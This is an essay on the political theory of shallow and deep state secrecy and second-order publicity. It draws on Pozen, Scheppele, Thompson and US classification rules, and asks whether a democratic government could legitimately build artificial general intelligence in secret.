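# Shallow and Deep Secrecy, Second-Order Publicity, and the Legitimacy of a Secret AGI Project

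## Why do democracies keep secrets, and what is the objection?

State secrecy means that a government intentionally withholds information from its citizens, from foreign powers or from other parts of the same government. All democracies practise it, and lawyers and political theorists disagree about when they may. In *Deep Secrecy*, the American legal scholar David Pozen (2010) gives the example of an agency that holds photographs of detainee abuse. Suppose the public knows that the agency has the photographs and will not release them. People don't know exactly what the photographs show, but they can demand them, argue about them, and vote against a government that withholds them. Now suppose that nobody outside has any idea the agency holds evidence about detainees. Then it occurs to no one to ask for the photographs. Theorists call a secret shallow when outsiders know that it exists and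 deep when they do not, and many of them find deep secrets much harder to defend.

The argument is older than computers, but it now also applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A democratic government that set out to build AGI would have strong reasons to do so in secret. Whether it could do so legitimately depends on what makes any state secret legitimate.

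Pozen, following the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, defines a secret as information that one party intentionally conceals from another. A file that an agency has lost is therefore not a secret, and neither is a fact it never discovered. The person or office that conceals the information is the secret-keeper. Scheppele, who was writing about contracts and other private disputes, called the other party the "target", but that word fits governments poorly. If an intelligence service plots against a foreign leader, he is the target of the plot, but the service is also hiding it from the citizens who pay for the service and in whose name it acts. Pozen points out that those citizens may well have a better claim to the information than the leader does. "Outsider" is a more useful word for anyone from whom the keeper withholds the information, including legislators and officials in the same agency.

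### The case for secrecy

Pozen sorts the usual defences of state secrecy into four types. The most familiar is that adversaries would use the information. An army hides its plans and weak points, and an intelligence service hides its informants. The same reasoning covers some non-military matters, such as a currency devaluation, which would cause turmoil in the markets if it leaked early. Mark Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, cites the Americans who broke Japan's diplomatic codes before the attack on Pearl Harbor. If they had disclosed what they were reading, they would have lost the ability to read further messages. But Chinen also argues that a source deserves only as much protection as the value of its intelligence justifies, and that intelligence often has a modest influence on policy.

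Secrecy may also improve deliberation. Officials who meet in private are not playing to an audience, so they can float a bad idea, change their minds or tell a minister that he is wrong. James Madison reportedly said that the Constitutional Convention would never have adopted a constitution had it debated in public. When the British government refused to release the March 2003 Cabinet minutes on military action in Iraq, it similarly argued that ministers need a private space in which to challenge each other. But the minutes of a decision to go to war are also among the papers that citizens have most reason to want.

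Privacy is another defence of state secrecy. Governments hold a great deal of information about individuals, companies and their own staff, and releasing it could ruin people's reputations or do worse harm. The state keeps this information secret largely for the benefit of the people it concerns.

The remaining defence is that a blanket rule of silence costs less than a system in which somebody must read each document and decide whether to release it. This is the weakest of the four defences, because a large secrecy system is also expensive. It needs guards, vetting and constant attention, since a single leak can expose a whole set of connected secrets. Pozen counts expense as an argument against secrecy as well as for it.

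All of these defences appeal to the good consequences of secrecy, and critics can point to bad ones. Officials who work without outside criticism overlook facts and reinforce each other's biases. Some use secrecy to increase their own power or cover up abuses. Citizens who later learn what was hidden become harder to govern and slower to trust. With enough evidence, that dispute could perhaps be settled case by case. The democratic objection is different because it would apply even if the secret-keepers always chose well.

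### The democratic objection

In a democracy, the government's power is supposed to come from the consent of the governed, and consent requires some knowledge of what one is consenting to. Chinen observes that people do not regard an agreement as real if one side inappropriately withheld relevant facts. The same seems true of an agreement to be governed. The philosopher Christopher Kutz goes further, arguing that a citizen who does not know what her state is doing cannot tell whether she agrees with it, so she has no will on the matter that could authorize the state's actions.

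Secrecy also damages citizens' ability to judge their government afterwards. Rahul Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* (2007) examines its effect on elections, public opinion and public debate, the three means by which citizens ordinarily keep watch on officials. Voters cannot reward or punish actions they don't know about. Public opinion loses its independence when the government controls the facts on which people form it. Sagar cites a study of half a century of American polling in which Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro concluded that successive administrations had led opinion on foreign affairs rather than followed it. Debate suffers when officials withhold the evidence for their claims, because citizens can't rebut those claims and can only decide whether to trust the person making them. When Alberto Gonzales was US Attorney General, for example, he said that a warrantless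 surveillance programme had been extremely helpful in protecting the country from terrorist attacks, but that he could give no examples because the programme was highly classified.

The lead-up to the 2003 Iraq war shows how high the stakes can be. Chinen, following the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, recounts how the Bush administration spent months making its case to Congress and the United Nations. It relied partly on classified information to claim that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and that his regime had links to the terrorists who had attacked the United States. Both claims turned out to be false. There was plenty of public debate, but most participants had no way to check the evidence central to it.

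In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), Thompson explains that a democracy may keep some secrets because its citizens want some policies that work only in secret. Suppose the police plan to place an undercover officer inside a criminal gang. Most citizens would probably approve, but to find out for certain, the police would have to describe the plan publicly, which would alert the gang. Asking for direct consent would therefore ruin the plan. Chinen quotes Thompson's statement of this dilemma, "the act of evaluating defeats the policy". Pozen reports that Thompson compared it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics, on which measuring a particle disturbs it.

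As Sagar stresses, Thompson sees this conflict as one within democracy rather than between democracy and a rival value such as security. Democratic accountability requires publicity, but a democratic people may also legitimately want its government to do things that publicity would ruin. Forbidding all secrets and allowing unlimited secrecy would therefore both override the people's wishes, though in different ways.

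The dilemma applies only where disclosure would defeat a policy that citizens would want, though officials are sometimes tempted to claim it more broadly. It does not apply when a ministry hides a report to spare the minister embarrassment, since disclosure would leave the policy intact. Outsiders often cannot tell these cases apart, because estimating the harm of a disclosure requires knowing the secret. The executive therefore makes the estimate, which Sagar compares to asking a suspect to supply the evidence.

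### Democratic legitimacy

Democratic legitimacy is a government's right to exercise power, which it has because citizens authorized it and can hold it to account. Citizens authorize it beforehand by electing officials and, through their representatives, making the laws that limit those officials' powers. They hold it to account afterwards, when officials must explain what they did and can be voted out or otherwise removed by citizens.

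Dorota Mokrosinska (2018), in *Why states have no right to privacy*, treats citizens as a principal and the government as the agent that acts on their behalf. She uses the comparison to reject the privacy scholar Alan Westin's view that a government has a right to privacy much as a person does. Calling something private means saying that it is nobody else's business. A stockbroker who ruins her client cannot say that about her trades, however much freedom he gave her to make them, because she owes him an account of his money. A government is in the same position with its citizens. Mokrosinska concludes that a government may still have a right to keep secrets, but that this right depends on its relationship with its citizens and does not belong to the state by nature.

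This partly avoids Thompson's dilemma. Citizens cannot approve a particular undercover operation in advance, but they can approve the general practice, decide who may use it and on what conditions, and examine the results later. Pozen thinks that when the public expressly grants such authority, and officials apply it faithfully and submit to review afterwards, the arrangement is a victory for democracy and not merely a concession to necessity. Theorists call openness about the rules of secrecy, rather than about the secrets themselves, second-order publicity.

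Mokrosinska's reply to Kutz is more ambitious. She argues that a democratic government's decisions bind citizens because of their source, not their content. People obey a tax law they think foolish, for example, because a legitimate legislature passed it. If authority works like that, citizens need not know the content of every decision to have authorized it. This loosens the link between knowledge and consent, but it does less for accountability, the other half of legitimacy, because someone must eventually learn what the government did before anyone can hold it to account.

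### How the United States classifies information

The United States has a published set of rules for its secrets, the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), usually known as Executive Order 13526. Barack Obama issued it as an instruction to the executive branch. It remains the governing text, as the director of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the National Archives office that supervises the system, confirmed in August 2026 in ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

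Only certain officials may classify new information: the president, the vice president, agency heads, and people to whom they have delegated the power in writing. Such an official must establish that

- the government owns or controls the information, or that someone produced it by or for the government;
- it belongs to one of eight categories, among them military plans, intelligence activities, and scientific or technological matters relating to national security;
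- its unauthorized release could reasonably be expected to damage national security, in a way that the official can identify or describe.

The expected damage determines the level. Ordinary damage makes a document Confidential, serious damage makes it Secret, and "exceptionally grave" damage makes it Top Secret. The official also sets a date for declassification, normally no more than 25 years away, with exceptions such as the identities of confidential human sources. Anyone who later quotes or summarizes the material must copy its markings.

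The order forbids officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare anyone embarrassment, and it requires them to leave information unclassified when they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy. These rules are hard to apply. Pozen reports 23,421,098 classification activities in fiscal year 2008 alone. According to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*, the Air Force acknowledged in an August 2026 notice that error rates were high and overclassification was frequent, with hundreds of officials relying on outdated programs. An outsider who wants a document declassified can appeal to a panel of senior officials, but ISOO puts the queue at over 1,200 cases. More than half are there because an agency missed its own deadline for answering.

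To read a classified document, a person needs a favourable security determination, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know" its contents for their work. The government restricts access to some information further through special access programmes. Only the heads of the State, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Justice departments, the Director of National Intelligence, and their principal deputies may create one, unless the president authorizes someone else. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal access rules will not protect it. They must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small and review the programme every year. ISOO's director has a right of access, but for extraordinarily sensitive programmes the agency head may deny access to the rest of the director's staff.

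Some special access programmes are "unacknowledged", which means that officials classify even their existence and purpose. So anyone can read the rules for creating such programmes and still not know that a given one exists.

### Why a government might build AGI in secret

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The word "general" distinguishes it from software that excels at a single task, such as playing chess.

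On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". As MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* explains, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one under the existing legal definition. A federal document with "super intelligence" in its title may therefore be about an ordinary chatbot, so the title is not evidence of an AGI programme.

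The main reason for a government to build AGI in secret would be the familiar one of keeping an advantage over adversaries. A state with such a system could apply it to weapons design, codebreaking, military planning and scientific research, and would want to be the only state that could. Much of the advantage would lie in the methods and, above all, the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A thief could copy both, and anyone who copied the weights would have the model. These are reasons to hide the project's contents. A government might also hide the project's existence, for fear that rival states would speed up their own work or try to sabotage it. Or it might simply want to avoid an argument at home, a motive that none of the four defences of secrecy covers.

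The US government already treats advanced AI partly as a security matter. In June 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), Trump signed a cybersecurity order encouraging private developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. The order falls well short of the proposals for a national AGI project.

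If the government started such a project, officials could conceal much of it under existing classification rules. Executive Order 13526 lets them classify scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and they could put the most sensitive parts in a special access programme. Some of the work would remain unclassified, because the order bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. They also could not use the order to classify a private laboratory's own results unless the laboratory had produced them for the government or the government had taken control of them.

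## What makes a secret shallow or deep?

The distinction between shallow and deep secrets began as an idea about private disputes. In *Legal secrets*, Scheppele (1988) examined which secrets the courts let people keep. In one case, the seller of a house had not told the buyer that the water was off for twelve hours a day, and the court held that he should have. In another, a tobacco buyer in New Orleans knew that a blockade was about to end and that prices would rise. The seller did not know, and the court allowed the buyer to keep quiet.

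Some legal scholars explained such rulings by economic efficiency. According to *The Law's Secrets* (Marx, 1990), a review of the book, they treat information as a kind of property and hold that judges protect a secret when people would not otherwise bother to find the information. Scheppele thought judges were closer to asking which rules the parties could have agreed to live under. Someone choosing those rules in advance would want to be told about secrets that could do her great harm and secrets she could never discover herself. She could accept silence about facts that either side could easily have learned, which is presumably how Scheppele's theory accounts for the tobacco buyer.

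According to Scheppele, it matters whether someone could have discovered a secret because only a person outside a shallow secret can make a rational decision about whether to search for it. Pozen illustrates this with an employee whose boss held a closed-door meeting last week to discuss her performance. If she knows about the meeting but not what people said there, the secret is shallow, and she can ask the boss, sound out a colleague, or decide that it isn't worth the trouble. If she doesn't know there was a meeting, the secret is deep, and she can do none of these things, however clever or careful she is, because she has no reason to start looking.

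Scheppele concluded that deep secrets are presumptively unjust and that the law should make people disclose them unless there is a compelling reason not to. If the outsider had a plausible claim to the information, her complaint is close to one of fraud. Hiding a secret's existence as well as its content may also suggest that the secret-keeper is embarrassed by it or cares little about the outsider's interests. But depth doesn't prove bad faith. Pozen points out that a surprise birthday party is also a deep secret, and its host means well.

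Marx admired the book but thought its evidence would be stronger if people other than Scheppele had also classified the court cases. He also noticed that its analysis leaves out hints, since it treats people as either telling a secret or keeping it. That omission may be small in a study of house sales, but it matters more for governments, which often hint by declining to comment, releasing documents with half the lines blacked out, or saying that "all options are on the table".

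### From private deals to the state

Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson applied the distinction to governments in a few pages of *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996). By Pozen's account, they call a policy a shallow secret if citizens at least suspect that certain officials are considering it but can't tell what the officials decided, and a deep secret if nobody suspects anything.

Gutmann and Thompson's reasoning resembles Scheppele's. Citizens who know that officials are keeping something from them can at least challenge those officials and demand disclosure, which citizens who suspect nothing cannot do. Gutmann and Thompson add that a deep secret also makes related information less likely to come out. But they worry about a citizenry that cannot oversee its government, whereas Scheppele worries about an individual who cannot make a sensible choice.

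Kitrosser (2007) brought the distinction into American constitutional law in *Secrecy and Separated Powers*, which is about executive privilege, the right that presidents claim to withhold information from Congress and the courts. Her best example is the tapes that Richard Nixon made of conversations in the Oval Office. The Senate committee investigating Watergate learned of the tapes only because it could question a former aide, Alexander Butterfield. His answer revealed none of their contents, but Congress and the prosecutors now knew what to ask for, and they went to court to get it. Kitrosser observes that secrets often come in layers like this, so that removing one exposes the next.

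She argues that the US Constitution permits some government secrecy, provided that it stays "shallow and politically checkable". She explains the phrase with a spectrum that runs from very shallow secrets, whose existence and basic nature people know, to very deep secrecy, in which citizens do not know even the policies under which officials keep secrets. The Nixon tapes were a very shallow secret after Butterfield's testimony. So was an intelligence briefing that George W. Bush received in August 2001, because people knew before its release that it dealt with a possible airline hijacking organized by Osama bin Laden.

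In the middle of Kitrosser's spectrum, citizens are unaware of at least some secrets but know about the policy that allows them. She calls this secrecy minimally shallow or minimally deep depending on how visible the policy is, how easily people can change it through politics, and how easily the public or Congress can use the law to demand information.

Pozen complains that Kitrosser uses the terms only as shorthand and offers no theory of depth. This seems a little harsh, since she does list factors, though they describe the system that produces secrets more than the individual secrets. For example, an unacknowledged special access programme is a deep secret by Gutmann and Thompson's test if nobody suspects it exists. On Kitrosser's spectrum, the same programme belongs somewhere in the middle, because the rules for creating it are public.

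### Pozen's scale

Pozen finds the earlier definitions unsatisfactory in three respects. First, Scheppele and most of those who followed her imply that every secret is either deep or shallow. Pozen imagines one outsider who has no idea, and no way of learning, that officials are withholding an immense body of information, and another who knows all the circumstances and can easily predict what the secret contains. Most people are somewhere between these two. It is unclear whether a secret is still deep once someone vaguely senses that she is missing something, or once that sense becomes slightly more concrete. Any cut-off would need criteria that the earlier definitions did not supply.

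He also thinks that a government has too many parts to be treated as one secret-keeper facing one outsider, a model that suits a contract between two people. In a government, some officials know a secret, others could find it out if they tried, and others have no idea it exists. The same secret can therefore be shallow for a minister but deep for the legislature and the public.

His remaining complaint, which he calls the problem of specification, is that the depth of a secret depends on how broadly one describes it, and hardly any secret is deep if the description is general enough. Every employee knows that her boss will assess her at some point, so in one sense she can't be completely surprised to hear of a meeting held for that purpose. Everyone also knows that the president is trying to defeat terrorists, so in the same sense nobody can be completely surprised by any method he uses.

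Pozen instead places each secret on a scale from deep to shallow, using four indices: how many people know of it, what sorts of people they are, how much they know, and when they know it. He illustrates these with an imaginary plot by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to assassinate a foreign prime minister. At first, nobody outside the agency, except a few White House officials, has any reason to suspect the plot.

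On the first index, to "know of" a secret means to know that there is something one doesn't know. The more people who do, the shallower the secret is. It is also more likely to become even shallower, because more people can leak it and those who have only part of the story can pool their guesses. Suppose the president announces that the United States will remove the prime minister "by any means necessary" unless he gives up power, or a newspaper reports plans for unspecified covert action against an unnamed foreign leader. Neither mentions assassination, but thousands of people now know that something is going on and can start listing the likely methods and targets. The prime minister's own intelligence officers can do the same, which is one reason the CIA would prefer the president to say nothing.

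The kinds of people who know a secret can matter more than their number. CIA officers tend to have similar backgrounds and aims, and they work where concealment is normal. Suppose several Justice Department lawyers learn that some sort of assassination plot is in the works. They barely increase the number of people who know, but their main duty is to enforce the law, and both American and international law forbid the assassination of foreign leaders. They would probably object, and if they could not stop the plot by themselves, they might take their case to other officials, spreading the secret further. Telling the same number of additional CIA officers would probably have had much less effect. Pozen admits that he has no neat formula for deciding when two officials count as different types.

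How much people know depends on whether they understand that officials are concealing something, whether they know the secret's basic outline, and whether they know how to find out the rest. The public learns from the president's threat which leader is in danger, but not what the government intends to do to him. The newspaper report reveals that the action is covert without identifying its target. Each disclosure makes the plot a somewhat shallower secret, and together they would reveal much of it.

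Timing complicates the other three measures because a secret can start out very deep and become shallower in stages. Pozen gives most weight to disclosures that come while outsiders can still influence the policy. If the public learned of the plot immediately after the prime minister's death, he would still consider it a deep secret, since by then nobody could argue against it or stop it. He accepts that officials sometimes have good reason to delay disclosure, because telling people earlier would ruin the policy. He thinks such a reason may justify keeping a deep secret but doesn't make the secret shallower.

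Pozen's definition combines these indices. A government secret is deep when a few officials in similar positions hide its existence from everyone else, inside and outside the government, so that nobody else can learn about, check or influence how they use the information. A secret is shallow when ordinary citizens understand that officials are withholding relevant information and have some ability to estimate what it is.

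A secret can fall between these definitions, as the assassination plot would if the CIA told Congress and the courts about it but not the public. Pozen isn't entirely consistent about such cases. He says that no bright line divides deep secrets from shallow ones, but later says that one fairly bright line remains, because the public always knows that a shallow secret exists and never knows that a deep one does. By that rule, the plot would still be deep after Congress heard of it, though less deep than before. Whether to draw the line there hardly affects how one ranks secrets, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to forbid deep ones.

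He also does not say how to weigh the indices against each other. The definition suggests that a programme known to 300 people in one agency is a deeper secret than one known to ten people in five agencies, because depth depends partly on whether the people who know are alike and whether anybody else can check them. But two careful readers could rank the programmes differently.

Even so, the definition suggests where to look for deep secrets. Pozen expects to find them mostly in the executive branch, because legislatures and courts do much of their work in public, through hearings, trials, statutes and published opinions. Congress also contains rival parties, each with a reason to expose the other's misconduct. The intelligence budget is only an apparent exception, because everyone knew that there was one and many people knew roughly what it covered. Within the executive, he expects deep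 secrets above all in national security, where there is often a real adversary and where people would protest against some of the policies. Cover stories make secrets deeper, and illegal programmes tend to be deeper secrets than legal ones, because people assume that officials obey the law and so do not look for lawbreaking.

### What exactly was the secret?

Gutmann and Thompson's example of a deep secret is the US government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. In one series, from 1945 to 1947, Manhattan Project researchers injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium, six with uranium and five with polonium, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), an official inquiry of the 1990s. The researchers wanted to learn how the body processes these metals so that they could protect nuclear weapons workers. They did not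 expect the injections to benefit the patients. The patients, except perhaps those given polonium, probably did not know this and so could not have consented to it.

Pozen asks why this was a deep secret at all. Congress had declared war publicly, and everyone knew that the president was directing the war and that the armed forces would hide some of their methods from the enemy. The secret was shallow if described as "military research", since citizens knew that such secrets existed, but deep if described as "tests on human subjects", which almost nobody suspected. Gutmann and Thompson do not explain why they chose the narrower description. Pozen supposes that they chose it because the experiments were so unexpected. He finds the same ambiguity in the atomic bomb, since people expected new weapons but hardly anyone expected a nuclear one.

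The inquiry's findings make the broader description less convincing. Some of the injections took place after the war had ended, so the declaration of war can't have prepared the public for all of them. They also weren't weapons research in the usual sense. Even an accurate description of a secret may not help outsiders discover it. One could accurately have described the injections as research into workers' health, but that would have led nobody to suspect what was happening, and might have reassured people.

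Pozen answers this partly with the idea of notice, which is how much an outsider can anticipate, from public facts and rules, about what officials are withholding. Americans expect their government to use undercover agents against foreign terrorists and to classify documents that name those agents. They don't know who the agents are, but they had such secrets in mind when they accepted a system of classification. During World War II, they could also expect the president to hide which German cities he planned to bomb. They had no comparable warning that doctors might inject patients with plutonium. A published rule that lets officials classify certain kinds of information gives citizens some notice of everything classified under it, but much less notice of things they never imagined or thought they had forbidden.

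Notice helps by replacing a question about words with one about expectations, but applying it still takes judgement, and Pozen does not claim otherwise. Expectations differ from person to person. He says that the atomic bomb may have been unpredictable "at least to non-experts", which leaves open whether a secret is shallow when physicists could have guessed it and voters could not. A public might also be so cynical that it expects its government to do almost anything, and it would be odd if that made all of the government's secrets shallow. Pozen could reply that people who are only cynical in general still don't know what to ask about or where to ask, and his third index takes both into account. On that reading, notice has to be specific enough for someone to act on it. This fits Scheppele's original reason for caring about depth, since a person who vaguely expects the worst still can't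 decide whether to search for anything in particular.

It can also be hard to establish what people knew. When newspapers reported on the government's radiation experiments in late 1993, most Americans were startled, but some people replied that the reports contained nothing new. Researchers had described such experiments in medical journals, and the popular press had covered some of them. ACHRE wrote that people had called them "the darkest of secrets and yet no secret at all". An article in a medical journal is not a secret under Scheppele's definition, because nobody is concealing it. But most citizens will never read it, so a government that publishes something obscurely can leave them almost as ignorant as if it had concealed it.

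Officials did conceal the plutonium injections. In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, who had been deputy medical director of the bomb project, recommended declassifying a report on two of the patients, which he thought the existing guidelines allowed. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that took over the project the following month, soon decided against it. ACHRE's *The AEC's Reaction* quotes a Commission declassification officer who warned that the report could expose the government to a "devastating lawsuit" and the accompanying publicity. In July 1947 a government laboratory asked again, reporting that its biology and health directors thought declassification would not harm the national interest, but the Commission still refused.

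A fuller report, begun in 1950, became the basis for safety procedures wherever people handled plutonium, but the public could not see it until 1971. Someone could have followed those procedures for twenty years without learning that the figures behind them came from uninformed hospital patients.

On Pozen's indices, the injections were a very deep secret. Few people knew of them, and many of those who did were doctors and officials with a shared interest in avoiding a lawsuit. Most of the patients themselves did not know. When the Commission re-examined surviving patients in 1973, it still withheld the purpose from them, and it told relatives of patients who had died that the study concerned past medical treatment. The public learned of the injections in the 1970s, decades too late to affect them. The polonium patients reportedly volunteered after hearing about "the general problem", so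 the secret was much shallower for them than for patients at other hospitals who did not know they were part of an experiment.

### Closely guarded secrets and open secrets

The theorists use "deep secret" differently from everyday speech, where it usually means one that somebody guards closely or cares about a great deal. Pozen cites a 2006 editorial in which the *New York Times* complained of the "deep secrecy" surrounding Congress's conference committees, where members of the House and Senate negotiate behind closed doors. To complain at all, the newspaper had to know that the committees were meeting and that it was missing something, so the secrecy was shallow in Scheppele's sense.

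How well someone guards a secret is therefore separate from how deep it is. Governments protect their nuclear launch codes about as carefully as they protect anything, but the codes are a shallow secret because everyone knows they exist. A deep secret may need little protection, because nobody looks for it.

Open secrets are at the shallow extreme, since the public knows all about them but the government refuses to confirm them. Pozen's example, taken from the philosopher Leszek Kołakowski, is the Soviet Union under Stalin. Everybody knew that certain acts could get a person sent to a labour camp, although the authorities published no list of them. The Communist Party wanted people to know, so that they would be afraid and obey. But it didn't want to admit this officially, because that would have invited scrutiny at home and criticism abroad. It also made people complicit in the lie by requiring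 them to deny what they all knew.

Soviet citizens knew plenty about this secret but could do nothing about it, so a secret can be extremely shallow and still be a means of oppression. It was not, in Kitrosser's phrase, "politically checkable." The employee in Pozen's example benefits from knowing about the meeting because she can safely ask what happened there, whereas under Stalin asking could itself be dangerous.

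### Later uses and a criticism

In 2010 the National Security Archive, an American research group that requests and publishes government documents, recommended Pozen's work on shallow and deep secrecy to others who file requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Requesters can hardly ask for a document that they have no reason to think exists. The group noted his proposal that governments disclose secret activities in general terms, but it was still very troubled by his conclusion that there is a large space between total exposure and total concealment. Presumably it worried that a government could choose any point between the two and call itself open.

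Law & Liberty's *Our Secretive Presidency*, a review of Kitrosser's later book *Reclaiming Accountability*, uses the distinction to explain how a president can hide damaging information from everyone but his closest advisers. Outsiders sometimes know that he is withholding something and sometimes don't know that there is anything to withhold.

The scale may distract from what a secret conceals. Condon, a law professor at Seton Hall University, argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that hide illegal conduct. Pozen himself says that some shallow secrets are highly objectionable because of their subject, and that some deep ones are benign. He designed the scale to compare secrets without judging their contents, which is useful to citizens who haven't seen the contents. But a secret can therefore be shallow and still be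 indefensible. For example, the agency with the photographs of detainee abuse could tell everyone that it has them and still be hiding evidence of a crime.

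## Can citizens approve a secret by approving its rules?

Officials may withhold election results until the polls have closed so that early figures cannot sway people who have yet to vote. Pozen includes this among the secrets that many people would think good for democracy. For a few hours voters don't know the results, but they know that officials are withholding them, why, and until when, and they could elect representatives who promised to change the rule.

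In *Democratic Secrecy*, Thompson sets a general condition for first-order secrecy, which means withholding the content of a particular decision, process or document. He thinks a government may practise it only if it has used an open process to justify its decision to keep the secret. Second-order publicity therefore has to cover that decision and the reasons for it as well as the rules. A tax office could meet the condition without disclosing any tax returns. Pozen observes that people who worry about privacy want the government to keep its information about them very secret, but to be very open about its rules for collecting and sharing it.

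Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, finds two separate justifications for secrecy in Thompson's essay, that it is necessary and that the government meets the condition of second-order publicity. She also sees a hint of hypothetical consent in his remark that citizens, given the opportunity, might well agree to policies that publicity would ruin. Second-order publicity is much stronger than the other two ideas because it requires an open debate, whereas an official can persuade herself in private that a secret is necessary or that citizens would agree to it if they knew.

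A government still needs open rules when its secrecy is only temporary or partial. Promising to reveal everything eventually, or revealing the outline of a policy now and keeping back the details, does not by itself meet Thompson's condition. Later disclosure lets citizens punish the officials responsible, but it can't undo a war, and unless a rule fixes the date, the officials who keep the secret also decide when to end it. Partial disclosure can come early enough for people to object, but the officials choose which part to reveal, and that part may give a false impression of the whole. Both work better when an open decision has settled the terms beforehand, as it does with election results.

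The arrangement is much older than Thompson's essay. Pozen notes that the US Constitution mentions secrecy only once, in a clause that requires each house of Congress to publish a journal of its proceedings except for the parts that "in their Judgment require Secrecy". Anyone could read and debate that rule before the states ratified the Constitution. Pozen thinks the clause's basic rule of publication reflects a view James Wilson expressed at the Constitutional Convention, that the people have a right to know what their agents are doing and legislators should not have the option of concealing it.

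In 1996, three years before Thompson's essay, the philosopher David Luban distinguished several degrees of publicity for official policy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Each person may know of a policy, people may also know that everyone else knows of it, or they may debate it critically. Thompson's condition is demanding by this measure because it calls for debate, though only about the rules of secrecy. Luban also thought the best way to get officials to adopt policies that could withstand publicity was to make it more likely that the policies would withstand it in practice.

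How much a government can discuss openly depends on what it is hiding. Gutmann and Thompson contrast particular secrets, such as names and targets, with general secrets, such as plans and goals. A legislature can debate whether the police should use undercover officers without identifying any of them, but it can't debate a goal it doesn't know the government has.

A single programme can involve both kinds of secret. *Necessary but Illegitimate* (Mokrosinska 2022) discusses the secret prisons that the CIA ran in Poland between 2002 and 2004. The prisons' addresses were particular secrets, while the policy of letting a foreign agency hold prisoners secretly on Polish soil was a general one, which the Polish government would neither confirm nor deny. Its leaders valued the American alliance as protection against Russia. Poles did not need the addresses to debate whether the alliance justified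 the policy, although the debate might well have ended the programme. Thompson accepts that some policies would fail if officials disclosed even their general nature, but Pozen notes that Thompson gives no examples.

### The argument in three moments

Pozen divides the case for approving secrets through their rules into three moments. At Time One, citizens decide democratically how much and what kinds of openness to give up. At Time Two, officials keep particular secrets under those rules, and citizens may be unable to tell whether they approve of what the officials are doing. At Time Three, citizens learn enough to evaluate what the officials did.

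Undercover agents are the easiest example. Suppose a legislature passes a law that allows the police to place officers inside criminal gangs if a judge agrees and the officers commit no violent crimes. The newspapers report the debate, and some members vote against the bill. A year later, an officer joins a gang under a false name, and only a few colleagues and the judge know about it. The police later make arrests, the officer testifies, and defence lawyers question her about everything she did. Nobody outside that small group could have approved her operation in advance, but the public had approved operations of that kind and eventually learned the details of this one.

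It is somewhat odd for a people to govern itself by agreeing not to know what its government is doing. Pozen admits the tension but considers it one case of a more general paradox. Whenever a self-governing people adopts legal limits, such as a constitution, it restricts what it can do later, when it may want something else. Most people accept these limits because they think the earlier decision was also theirs.

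A decision to allow secrecy is the citizens' own only if they could tell what they were deciding. Pozen cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who argues that appeals to an earlier commitment stop being useful once it is unclear or controversial what the people committed themselves to. The rules must therefore be definite enough for citizens to anticipate the kinds of secrets officials will keep. The law on undercover officers meets this standard fairly well. A law that let the police "take such confidential measures as security requires" would not, even if the same legislature passed it after an equally long debate.

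The approval must also be real, but that doesn't require every citizen to study the rules. Sagar suggests a reasonable standard in discussing how citizens watch their officials. He argues that for elections to work as oversight, citizens must have a right to information and be free to form independent opinions, but they need not exercise that right or freedom. By that standard, citizens can approve secrecy rules if they are able to read them, argue about them and change them through their representatives, even if most never do.

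The American rules do only moderately well here. Executive Order 13526 is public, but a president issued it, and a later president can replace it without a vote in Congress. Citizens have approved it mainly by electing presidents. There is a stronger case that they have approved the Freedom of Information Act, because Congress passed it, including its exemptions. One exemption lets agencies withhold internal deliberations from before a decision.

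Officials may want to rely on imagined approval instead. Pozen thinks only a severe view of democracy would condemn an official who has legal authority to act in secret and persuasive reasons to believe that the public would agree. But in his example a law gives the official her authority, so she only has to imagine what people would think of a particular use of it. Imagined approval of the rules themselves would be worth much less. Gutmann and Thompson argue that publicity helps make a policy desirable, presumably because people improve a proposal by arguing about it. An official who only imagines the argument doesn't get those improvements, and she is likely to decide it in her own favor.

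Finally, the review at Time Three has to take place. Mokrosinska's *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, gives an example of how it can fail. Britain's freedom of information law allows the executive to veto disclosure in exceptional circumstances, and the government used this power to withhold the March 2003 Cabinet minutes on Iraq. The Information Commissioner, an official who can order disclosure, complained that the government was vetoing most orders to release Cabinet minutes. The Commissioner could hardly imagine how the most significant Cabinet proceedings would become known in less than thirty years if that continued. By then most of the ministers would have retired or died, and voters could no longer hold them to account.

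### Minimal and maximal publicity

Some people would reject this arrangement because it allows too much secrecy. The idea that the people have a right to know grew out of debates about press freedom after the Second World War, and Mokrosinska reports that its early advocates understood it very broadly. The legal scholar Thomas Emerson thought it covered all information in the government's possession. Harold Cross would have allowed secrecy only for "the most urgent public necessity". Mokrosinska places WikiLeaks, which published huge quantities of leaked documents, at the far end of this tradition because its version of the right allowed no state secrets.

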